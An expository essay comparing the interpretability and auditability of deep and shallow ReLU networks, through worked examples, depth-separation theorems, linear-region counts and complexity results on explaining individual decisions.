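# Interpretability and auditability of deep versus shallow neural networks

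## The question and its terms

A neural network is a function made up of many small calculations arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the function fits a set of examples, such as labeled photographs. A shallow network does nearly all its calculations in one layer, often a wide one, while a deep network passes intermediate results through several layers. A deep network can represent some functions with far fewer adjustable numbers than any shallow network needs.

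Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a network arrives at its outputs. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish whether the network meets a requirement. Depth plausibly affects both, but the direction is not obvious. A compact network, one that represents its function with fewer numbers than the alternatives, leaves less to read. But in a deep network each number acts on the results of earlier layers, so understanding what it does requires following a longer chain of computation.

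### A network worked by hand

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Layers of neurons between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

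Here is a ReLU network with one input x, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output y:

- First hidden layer: a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- Second hidden layer: c = ReLU(2a − 4b) and d = ReLU(2a − 4b − 0.5)
- Output: y = 2c − 4d

If x = 0.4, then a = 0.4, and b = 0 because x − 0.5 is negative. The sum 2a − 4b is 0.8, so c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, and the output is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

Depth is the number of hidden layers, and width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Both are two in this example. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) also counts the output layer, so in that paper a network with k hidden layers has depth k + 1. *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses "shallow" only for networks with exactly one hidden layer, but experimenters often use it for whichever network has fewer layers.

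Near x = 0.4, neuron b outputs zero and the other three output positive numbers. This pattern holds from x = 0.25 to x = 0.5, where the whole network computes the straight line y = 2 − 4x. The interval is a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network computes one linear function. Between 0 and 1 the network has four such regions. Its output rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, then rises and falls once more, with bends at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With more than one input, the regions are polyhedra, and researchers use their number as one measure of how complex a function a network can represent, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains.

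A network with one hidden layer can draw the same zigzag between 0 and 1:

y = 4 ReLU(x) − 8 ReLU(x − 0.25) + 8 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 8 ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both versions have four hidden neurons and thirteen parameters, counting those set to zero, so they differ only in arrangement. In the shallow version, each bend has its own neuron, and the bend's position appears in the formula. In the deep version, no parameter equals 0.25 or 0.75. To find those bends, a reader must work backwards from the second layer's threshold of 0.5 through the first layer, solving 2x = 0.5 on one side of the fold and 2 − 2x = 0.5 on the other.

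However, both layers of the deep version perform the same operation, folding the interval in half and stretching it back to full length, and a reader who notices this understands the entire function. The shallow version lists the bends without showing the repetition. With a third fold, the deep network has 19 parameters and the shallow one has 25, and the gap widens as more folds are added.

### Four ways of checking a network

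Whether this matters depends on what the person checking the network needs. Inspection means examining weights and activations (the values neurons output for a given input) to learn how the network reaches its results. It requires parts that a person or a program can read, so the hidden positions of the bends directly make inspection harder.

Verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a set, or finding a counterexample. For example, one might claim that the zigzag network outputs at least 0.8 whenever x lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Testing individual inputs can't prove this, because infinitely many would remain untested. But the interval covers parts of only two linear regions, which meet at 0.25, so the lowest output must occur at 0.2, 0.25 or 0.3. The outputs there are 0.8, 1 and 0.8, which proves the claim. A stronger claim, that the output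 is at least 0.9, fails at x = 0.2. Neither result requires understanding the fold. Verification requires a guaranteed bound on the output, and a tight bound is hard to obtain for a large network, which has far too many regions to check one by one.

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a model, with a stated level of access, to judge whether it meets a requirement. Sometimes the auditor can only send inputs and record the answers. An auditor of a lending model, for example, might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. This test runs the same way whether the network has one layer or a hundred. An auditor who also has the weights can inspect the model's internals and verify its properties.

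Certification means that an authority has accepted a system on the basis of stated evidence. The evidence may include a proof about the network, but it may also consist of test results and records of how the developer collected the training data. Depth matters to certification only if it makes the evidence the authority has agreed to accept harder or easier to produce.

Some philosophers hold that users can often do without readable parts. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) studied the Event Horizon Telescope, the group of radio observatories that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque machine-learning method is reliable without examining its internal workings, much as scientists came to trust microscopes before they understood them, provided that other methods independently check the result.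 The argument depends mainly on this condition, which is least likely to hold where a network does something that no other method can do.

### Same function or same size

"Deep versus shallow" can mean two comparisons. A same-function comparison is between a deep and a shallow network that compute the same function, whatever their sizes. A same-size comparison is between a deep and a shallow network with equal numbers of neurons or parameters, and these usually compute different functions. The two zigzag networks happen to fit both descriptions because they are tiny.

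With eight hidden neurons, a deep network can have more linear regions than a shallow one. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the maximum for a ReLU network with n₀ inputs and one hidden layer of n₁ neurons as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n₁, i) for i from 0 to n₀. For one input and eight neurons, the maximum is 1 + 8 = 9. Arranging the same eight neurons in four layers of two, with each layer repeating the fold, gives sixteen regions between 0 and 1 alone. The same paper reports the general result that deep ReLU networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. A trained network may have far fewer regions than its maximum.

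Suppose that a verification program takes ten times as long on the deep eight-neuron network as on a shallow eight-neuron network. The cause could be depth, or it could just as easily be that the deep network computes a more complicated function, with sixteen pieces instead of nine. A shallow network would need sixteen neurons to compute all sixteen pieces, and verifying it might take even longer. Comparing networks of the same size therefore can't show whether depth or the complexity of the function makes the program slow.

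The inference also fails in the other direction. If the deep network beats the sixteen-neuron shallow one on the same zigzag, that is evidence for compactness, but an engineer with a budget of eight neurons cannot infer from it what will happen when she trains one deep and one shallow network on the same data. Experimenters are usually in her position, because two trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function.

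### What "transparent" can mean

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, distinguished three senses of the word "transparent" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and later authors still use them.

Simulatability is a property of the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton distinguishes the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a nested set of if-else questions, because the tree may have thousands of branches but a single prediction follows only one path from top to bottom. In an ordinary feedforward network, by contrast, each prediction runs through every layer in full.

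Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. The argument relies on counting steps, so it supports the compact network only as far as step counts predict what people can follow. Researchers have no settled way to measure that. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes the lack of a protocol and instead uses a multiple-choice quiz about the outputs of formulas.

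Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A tree node labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard. The deep zigzag network meets it less well than its shallow counterpart, because 0.5 in its second layer corresponds to two different points on the input line. But Lipton warns against relying too heavily on readable weights. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. He adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs are no longer readable.

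Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that modern deep learning will work on a new problem. Stein and Raidl attribute this difficulty to neural-network training's sensitivity to the initial weights, feedback in the optimisation and sensitivity to the training data. Reducing the depth to one hidden layer does not generally restore the guarantee, because a shallow network trained by the same procedure has the same problems.

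The term "algorithmic transparency" has since changed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton's framework but uses the term to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Taken literally, this definition would count any network with published weights as transparent. Lipton advised that a claim about interpretability should specify one definition, so anyone who calls deep networks "less interpretable" should say in which sense.

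### Where opacity comes from

Lipton's senses of interpretability describe what a reader might want from a model. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines what prevents readers from getting it. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it predicts a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

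He starts with a model that everyone finds clear, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which scores each feature separately by its frequency in the data), adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a suspect property from an opaque network tells us little, because another source of opacity may remain, just as shortening a book's sentences does not make its topic easier. He tests five properties: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, parameters without defined meaning, and training in small batches whose order affects the outcome.

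Søgaard finds only size sufficient for inference-opacity. Each parameter of a million-parameter Naive Bayes model can still be read individually, but he argues that many problems have no answer involving only a few features. One can explain the verdict on a short film review by saying that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. For longer reviews, the list of relevant words exceeds what short-term memory can hold, so it no longer explains the verdict. The same large model is not training-opaque, because each parameter is a simple frequency that anyone can recompute. Compactness does not prevent training-opacity, since even a neural network with two parameters is training-opaque if the order of its training batches is lost.

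Søgaard concludes that instrumentality, his term for having parameters without defined meaning, is not enough to produce either kind of opacity. He compares a hidden neuron to a compound quantity in physics. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, yet a small decision tree with a node for mass is no harder to read because mass is a compound. If we can't understand a compound of very many inputs, he says, the cause is again size. The example favors his case somewhat, since mass already has a name and an established explanation. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more pessimistic about real networks, whose neurons tend to respond to odd mixtures of features and whose individual weights may, at worst, have no meaning at all. Søgaard's better example is clustering methods, which form categories with no ready counterpart in the world,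 but his evidence that these methods are transparent is mainly that people traditionally classify them that way.

Erasmus and Brunet object to the emphasis on size. In *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), they defend the thesis that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Prasetya replies that explanations which work by unifying many facts do get worse as they become more complex. Even if the thesis is true, it may be of little use to an auditor, who needs an explanation that a person can understand.

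Søgaard offers a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding them. This challenges Søgaard's hypothesis but does not clearly refute it, because ARC's standard of full understanding is demanding and Søgaard never says how small a model must be to count as small. Still, some of these models are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights again at every step of a sequence, so their chains of calculation are much longer than their parameter counts suggest.

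Søgaard's account is weakest on chain length. Depth is not among his five properties. In a footnote, he observes that some decision problems need exponentially many parameters in a single hidden layer but only linearly many in a deeper network. He grants that depth adds complexity through extra interactions, but maintains that opacity across architectures results from size. His view therefore favours the compact deep network when both networks compute the same function, and predicts that they are equally opaque when they are the same size.

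Elsewhere he concedes that a reader could not follow a sufficiently long sequence of ReLUs, but he counts this as "a recourse, again, to model size". The number of parameters and the length of the chain are different quantities, as the two thirteen-parameter zigzags show. Applying his own test to depth would mean rearranging the shallow zigzag into two layers and asking whether it has become opaque. It has not, since a patient reader with a pencil can still find every bend. His argument leaves open the empirical question of whether a thousand parameters in fifty layers would be more opaque than a thousand in one.

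## How much smaller a deep network can be

With two folds, the deep and shallow zigzag networks tie at thirteen parameters. With ten folds the deep network is about fifty times smaller.

### Ten folds of the tent map

Each layer of the zigzag network folds its input with the function g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), called the tent map after the shape of its graph between 0 and 1. Applying it k times produces 2ᵏ straight pieces. Telgarsky (2016) used this function in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* to prove one of the best-known theorems about depth.

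Ten applications require ten hidden layers of two neurons each. The first layer has two weights and two biases, each of the next nine has four weights and two biases, and the output has two weights and a bias. The network therefore produces 1,024 pieces with 20 hidden neurons and 4 + 54 + 3 = 61 parameters.

In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each neuron contributes a line with at most one bend, and adding neurons together cannot create a bend anywhere else. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 neurons. At three parameters per neuron plus an output bias, that is at least 3,070 parameters. The obvious construction spends one more neuron on the initial slope:

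y = 1024 ReLU(x) − 2048 ReLU(x − 1/1024) + 2048 ReLU(x − 2/1024) − …

Networks of intermediate depth can also produce the zigzag. Five folds make 32 pieces, and feeding one 32-piece zigzag into another gives all 1,024 pieces with two hidden layers. All four networks below compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
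| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

Most of the saving in neurons comes from the second hidden layer. Going from five layers to ten saves no neurons and only 32 parameters.

Suppose a reader wants the output at x = 0.3. With the deep network, she applies g ten times and gets 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, ending at 0.8. With the shallow network, she could add up the contributions of the 308 neurons active at 0.3. She could also use the list of bends to find the piece containing 0.3, which runs from 307/1024 to 308/1024, and read the answer off it.

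As with two folds, she can read the location of each bend directly only from the shallow network. In the deep network, each layer has a single threshold of 1/2. The tenth layer's threshold produces 512 of the 1,023 bends, the ninth layer's produces 256, and so on back to the first layer's, which produces one. Changing the tenth layer's threshold would move 512 bends, while changing a threshold in the shallow network moves one bend and changes the output everywhere to the right of it by a constant amount.

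The deep network can be described as "apply g ten times", and its 61 parameters take only five different values. The shallow network also has a short description, since its bends are evenly spaced and its weights alternate. Both descriptions are short because the function is regular. If every fold had its peak in a different place, the deep network would still have 61 parameters and 1,024 pieces, but neither network could be summarized in one line. A reader would have to compose ten different rules for the deep network, or look up 1,023 irregular positions for the shallow one.

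A parameter count also doesn't reflect how steep this function is. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), gives the steepest slope of the k-fold tent map as 2ᵏ, so with ten folds an input change of less than 0.001 can move the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm, roughly the accumulated size of its weights, and finds that depth has little or no advantage on this example by that measure. Every layer that stretches its input multiplies the norm, and a tent map scaled down to avoid the stretching no longer oscillates when composed with itself.

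### What the separation theorems prove

The bend-counting argument covers only exact copies with one hidden layer. Telgarsky extended it to approximate copies and to more layers by counting the intervals on which a function stays on one side of the value 1/2. Adding neurons to a layer adds intervals, while composing layers multiplies them. A ReLU network with m neurons in l layers has at most 2(2m/l)ˡ intervals. If the shallow network has at most a quarter as many intervals as the deep one, the two networks' outputs must be on opposite sides of 1/2 throughout at least a quarter of the deep network's intervals.

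His theorem states that for every whole number k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can approximate to within an average gap of less than 1/64 between their outputs. (He counts the output as a layer, so k layers means k − 1 hidden ones.) The theorem describes how the sizes grow, and it is weak for small networks. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 neurons, while the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024. The theorem first guarantees that the deep network is smaller at k = 13, where the deep network has 6,603 neurons in 4,402 layers.

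Sums of decision trees also can't approximate this function unless they have more than about 2 to the power k³ nodes in total, so a tree small enough to read could not replace the network. But such functions are rare. Telgarsky's companion theorem shows that any fixed network design, deep or not, will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the labels wrong on a large enough set of randomly labeled points. Depth therefore reduces the network size needed for certain patterns, but not for arbitrary data.

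The tent map needs only one input but many layers. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) instead considers many inputs and a single extra layer. Its target function depends only on the input's distance from the origin. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a network with two hidden layers can approximate this function with a number of parameters that grows polynomially with the number of inputs d. The first layer approximates the squared distance, one coordinate at a time, and the second applies a one-variable function to the result. A network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially in d to bring its average error below a fixed constant. The extra layer also makes the network in this construction easier to interpret, because the value passed between the layers is recognizable as the approximate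 squared distance.

In *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, Bresler and Nagaraj (2020) define a class of functions for each depth and prove that shallower networks approximate it at a strictly worse rate. Exponential gaps between two fixed depths are harder to prove, and nobody has proved one between ten and twenty hidden layers, for example. In *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) report that beyond three hidden layers such proofs run into known barriers in complexity theory.

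Other theorems count linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) proved that a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of width n can have on the order of (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^n₀ regions. With two inputs and five layers of eight neurons, the formula gives millions of regions, while a single layer of forty neurons can have at most 821.

### Trading width for depth

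Flattening some deep networks makes them exponentially larger. In 2017, Lu and colleagues posed the open problem of whether narrowing some wide networks does the same, and Vardi and colleagues later proved that it does not for ReLU networks. A network with width n and L layers (counting the output) has on the order of n²L parameters. They build a network whose width depends only on the number of inputs and which approximates the original with about L times as many parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The approximation holds to any chosen accuracy on a bounded set of inputs, except for an arbitrarily small fraction of them.

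The narrow network packs a whole layer's outputs into the digits of one number. If two neurons output 0.25 and 0.75, for example, a single neuron can carry both as 0.2575. The network then extracts the outputs one at a time with the tent map, multiplies each by its weight, and packs the results for the next layer. Some weights become exponentially large. Vardi and colleagues can keep every weight at or below 2, but doing so multiplies the parameter count by roughly another factor of nL.

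The packed network shows that a network with few parameters can still be almost impossible to read. It may have hardly more parameters than the original, but each neuron's value strings together unrelated quantities, which a reader would have to separate before working out what any of them meant.

### Two hidden layers are always enough

The theorems so far mostly concern approximation. Computing a function exactly is a separate problem, and its main question is how many hidden layers a ReLU network of unlimited width needs to compute any continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Researchers answered this only in October 2026.

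The number of hidden layers needed to represent any continuous piecewise linear function depends on how many are needed to compute the maximum of a list of numbers. This is because every such function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear expressions. A network can find a maximum by comparing numbers in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. Each round of comparisons takes one hidden layer, so eight numbers take three layers and a thousand take ten. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network could use fewer layers than this method.

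Bakaev and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by showing that two hidden layers can find the maximum of five numbers, where the tournament takes three. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* used a computer search to reach twelve numbers with two hidden layers. A month later, *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* still described it as "completely open" whether any constant number of layers would always be enough. Then Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) that two hidden layers are enough for every ReLU network. The result is very recent, but it has two separate proofs. An AI system translated one of them into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the researchers checked that the definitions and statements were faithful.

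A network with one hidden layer cannot compute some simple functions exactly. For example, the largest of 0, x and y has only three linear regions, and its creases on the plane are three rays that meet at the origin. Each neuron in a single hidden layer makes a crease along an entire straight line, equally sharp all the way, so no sum of such neurons can make a crease that stops at a point. A deep network can therefore sometimes be compared only with an approximate one-hidden-layer version of the same function, although an exact version with two hidden layers always exists.

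The two-hidden-layer version may be enormous, though. For eight numbers, the tournament needs 21 neurons, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) gives an explicit formula for the size of one such version, which for eight numbers has 37 neurons in the first layer and about 497 million in the second. Smaller ones may exist, but Zimmermann's construction already improves on the general recipe of Brunck and colleagues, and he calls extracting the explicit weights for long lists computationally intractable.

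The weights also become more delicate. Brunck and colleagues note that an exact two-hidden-layer network with rational weights must divide by every prime up to roughly the square root of the list's length. With whole-number weights, the old conjecture is true, so the tournament's depth is the minimum.

An inspector would prefer the deep network for computing the maximum. Each of its parts compares two numbers, and she can follow a number through the rounds of comparison. The two-layer network computes exactly the same function, but it does so through large cancellations among terms that mean little individually.

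### What training produces

Mathematicians chose all of these weights by hand or by proof. In practice, weights usually come from gradient descent, a training method that starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. The theorems give no reason to expect gradient descent to find a tent map.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted networks' activation regions before, during and after training. An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are switched on, and a network always has at least as many of these as linear regions. They proved that, for random starting weights, the average number of activation regions per unit of input volume is at most (T × neurons)^n₀ / n₀!, where n₀ is the number of inputs and T is a constant. The formula does not include depth, and a shallow network with the same number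 of neurons has about as many regions.

The bound requires that neurons' outputs do not change too steeply with the network's input and that the biases are not too concentrated. To create many regions, a neuron deep in the network must cross its threshold many times as the network's input changes. That takes either very steep slopes or very careful coordination between layers. The tent map has both, and its slope is already 512 going into the tenth layer, so T would have to grow exponentially with depth.

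Training could in principle create such weights, and Hanin and Rolnick concede that the theory does not guarantee that the slopes stay moderate. To check, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, dipped slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially.

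They then tried tasks on which extra regions should help, training networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The bound's prediction for 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the networks started near that number. Training increased the number by no more than a small constant factor, whatever the learning rate. Such a network could have tens of millions of regions, according to the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

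This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce the exponentially many regions that depth allows, at least in small fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional and residual networks but had not verified the details. The evidence is also weaker for realistic numbers of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, which rules nothing out. The image results therefore rely on counting regions on slices and lines through the input space. Counting over the whole space takes a lot of computation, and Serra and colleagues did it in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) for trained networks with only 22 hidden neurons.

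By these counts, same-size comparisons are somewhat fairer than the maxima suggest, because a trained deep network probably does not have vastly more regions than a trained shallow one with as many neurons. But the counts don't show that a shallow network of similar size could compute the same function, because that also depends on how the regions fit together. The function max(0, x, y) has only three regions, yet no network with a single hidden layer can reproduce it, however wide.

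In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) examined whether gradient descent can learn functions that need depth. They constructed data with a fractal structure, in which coarse patterns contain finer ones, that only deep networks can express efficiently. They proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail when most of the data depends on the finest details. Training may succeed when the coarse pattern accounts for much of the data, but then a shallower network can also do fairly well. For at least some of these distributions, they proved that training a deep network succeeds only if a shallower network can approximate the target well, and they conjecture that this holds in general.

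If the conjecture is right, training rarely finds the functions for which depth reduces network size the most. That would fit with reports that researchers can often train shallow networks to imitate deep ones. But an imitation that is right on most inputs can still be wrong on the ones an auditor cares about. In the fractal data, the shallower network misses the fine details, so replacing the deep network with it could remove the behavior that most needed checking.

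Depth saves parameters when someone builds the network from steps that repeat or nest, as in the tent map and the tournament, and a reader can also follow those steps. A trained deep network may save many parameters too, but the theorems don't prove that it does, and the region counts give some reason to doubt that the saving is exponential. To support a claim that her trained deep network is compact, an engineer would have to compare it with the best shallow network she can find for the same task.

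## Theoretical results on explaining one decision

An engineer who has shown that her deep network is compact may still have to explain why it gave a particular person a particular answer. Complexity theory, which studies how a computation's running time grows with the size of its input, offers one way to compare networks on this task. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its individual decisions have lower computational complexity. They also proved the most direct formal result about depth, which is that under certain assumptions, shallow ReLU networks are more interpretable in this sense than much deeper ones.

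### Three questions about a refused loan

Suppose a lender's model receives four yes-or-no facts about each applicant. It gives 3 points for a steady income, 2 for a clean credit record, 2 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and it approves anyone with at least 5 points. This model is a perceptron, a weighted sum followed by a threshold, with no hidden layers. It approves 7 of the 16 possible applicants. One applicant has a clean record and a home but no steady income and no savings, so she scores 3 and the model refuses her.

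Barceló and colleagues study three main queries about a decision like this:

- Minimum change required: what is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? Here it is one, since a steady income would bring her to 6 points and savings would bring her to 5.
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of her facts that guarantees the refusal, whatever the others are? Her lack of income is not enough, because someone with the other three advantages scores 5. Her lack of both income and savings is enough, because it caps the score at 3.
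- Counting completions: if some facts are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Without a steady income it is 1 in 8, and with one it is 6 in 8.

With four facts, anyone can answer these questions by listing all 16 possible applicants. With forty facts, there are about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, so the amount of computation depends on whether the model allows a shortcut.

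### What the answers cost

A perceptron allows a shortcut for the first query. Changing the applicant's income would add 3 points, changing her savings would add 2, and changing either of the other facts would lower her score. To find out whether k changes are enough, a program makes the k most helpful ones and checks the result. This works because the points for each fact do not depend on the other facts. The program can use a similar ranking to find the minimum sufficient reason.

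Barceló and colleagues also consider free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may rejoin. No question appears twice on any path. In one pass through the diagram, a program can find the fewest changes to the input that would reverse the decision. It starts at the final verdicts and works upward, recording at each question the fewest changes that would lead from there to the opposite verdict.

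Neither shortcut works in general for networks with hidden layers, labeled "multilayer networks" in the table. The table also includes a fourth query, which only checks whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
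| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

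Multilayer networks are the hardest class for the three yes-or-no queries. Neither of the two simpler classes is easier than the other on every query. Perceptrons and multilayer networks tie on counting, but counting is hard for a perceptron only when its weights have many digits. With small whole-number weights, a program can count a perceptron's completions in polynomial time, while the problem remains #P-complete for multilayer networks.

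### One hidden layer is already hard

These classes are the same for a shallow network as for a deep one. To see why, suppose the lender also asks for documents and has a list of pairs, such as "payslip or tax return" and "tax return or bank statement". A network approves applicants who supply at least one document from every pair. It needs one hidden neuron per pair, computing ReLU(1 − u − v), where u and v are 1 for a supplied document and 0 for a missing one. The neuron outputs 1 if both documents are missing and 0 otherwise, and the network approves when these outputs add up to 0.

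An applicant who has supplied no documents asks for the smallest number that would get her approved. This is the vertex cover problem, which is to choose as few points of a graph as possible so that every line has a chosen endpoint. Barceló and colleagues use this NP-complete problem to prove their result for multilayer networks. The document network has a single hidden layer and simple weights, so minimum change required is NP-complete even at that depth. Adding layers does not put the problem in a higher complexity class, because a program can always check a proposed set of changes by running the network.

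### Separating the number of changes from the size

To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which measures the effect of a chosen quantity separately from the size of the input. They chose k, the number of changes allowed.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if, for any fixed k, some algorithm solves it in polynomial time with an exponent that does not depend on k. Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable. A program can solve it in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, which is about a million steps for k = 10 and a graph of size 1,000. The clique problem, which asks for k points that are all joined to one another, probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable. Trying every group of ten points out of a thousand would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups, and researchers believe no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general.

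The W-hierarchy sorts such problems into levels. Level t concerns logic circuits of bounded depth in which every path from input to output passes through at most t gates with more than two inputs. The problem is to decide whether switching on exactly k inputs can switch on the output. Complexity theorists generally assume that each level is strictly harder than the one below.

Barceló and colleagues use a variant, the W(Maj)-hierarchy, in which every gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute the output of such a gate. For example, if x of a gate's three inputs are 1, then ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 1 when x is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Layers of neurons can therefore replace layers of gates.

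Barceló and colleagues prove that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum change required query is at least as hard as level t of this hierarchy and no harder than level 3t + 7. The query is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If levels 10 and 11 differ, the query is strictly harder for the 36-layer networks. The same argument applies to networks with 3t + 3 and 9t + 27 layers in general. These counts include the output layer, so the smallest case compares 5 hidden layers with 35.

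The gap is wide because the proof fixes each level only loosely. The proof does not compare networks with five hidden layers to networks with ten. It puts networks with one hidden layer at level 6 or below, so 23 hidden layers is the smallest depth at which it guarantees a harder query than for one hidden layer.

Even for networks with one hidden layer, the query is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the ordinary W-hierarchy collapses. Suppose each of the lender's requirements can be met by any document from a long list, rather than by either of two documents. The applicant's question then becomes the hitting set problem, which is complete for level 2 of that hierarchy. A network with one hidden layer can still represent these requirements, using one hidden neuron for each.

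### What the theorem assumes

Nobody has proved that the levels of the W(Maj)-hierarchy differ. The claim that they do is a normal kind of assumption in complexity theory, similar to assuming that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution.

The theorem also requires that the number of digits in each weight grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of neurons. The proof replaces each ReLU neuron with many on-off neurons, one for each whole-number value that neuron might output, and longer weights would require too many replacements. Networks with ordinary fixed-precision weights satisfy this condition, but the narrow networks of Vardi and colleagues do not, because they use exponentially large weights to pack a whole layer into one number.

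A more serious limitation is that the result concerns the worst case. The hard networks in the proof imitate logic circuits, and a trained network may be much easier to query. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that computational complexity is the definitive measure of interpretability. They prove the separation for only one of their queries, so a deeper network might not be harder to query for sufficient reasons.

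The difference hardly matters for short explanations. With forty facts, there are only 10,700 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all on a network of any reasonable depth. But in an image of 784 black-or-white pixels, there are about 10²² ways to change ten pixels, which is too many to try.

### Equal sizes and equal functions

In all these results, the computation required depends on the size of the network given to the auditor. Barceló and colleagues therefore compare networks of the same size. We can infer little from their theorem about a deep network and a shallow one that compute the same function, because the shallow one may be far larger.

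A shallow network could belong to the easier class and still take longer to explain than an equivalent deep network. Suppose a deep network with forty yes-or-no inputs has 1,000 parameters, and the smallest equivalent shallow network has a trillion. Running the deep network on every possible input takes roughly 10¹⁵ steps. Just reading the shallow network's parameters takes 10¹² steps, and an algorithm whose time grows with the square of the network's size would take 10²⁴.

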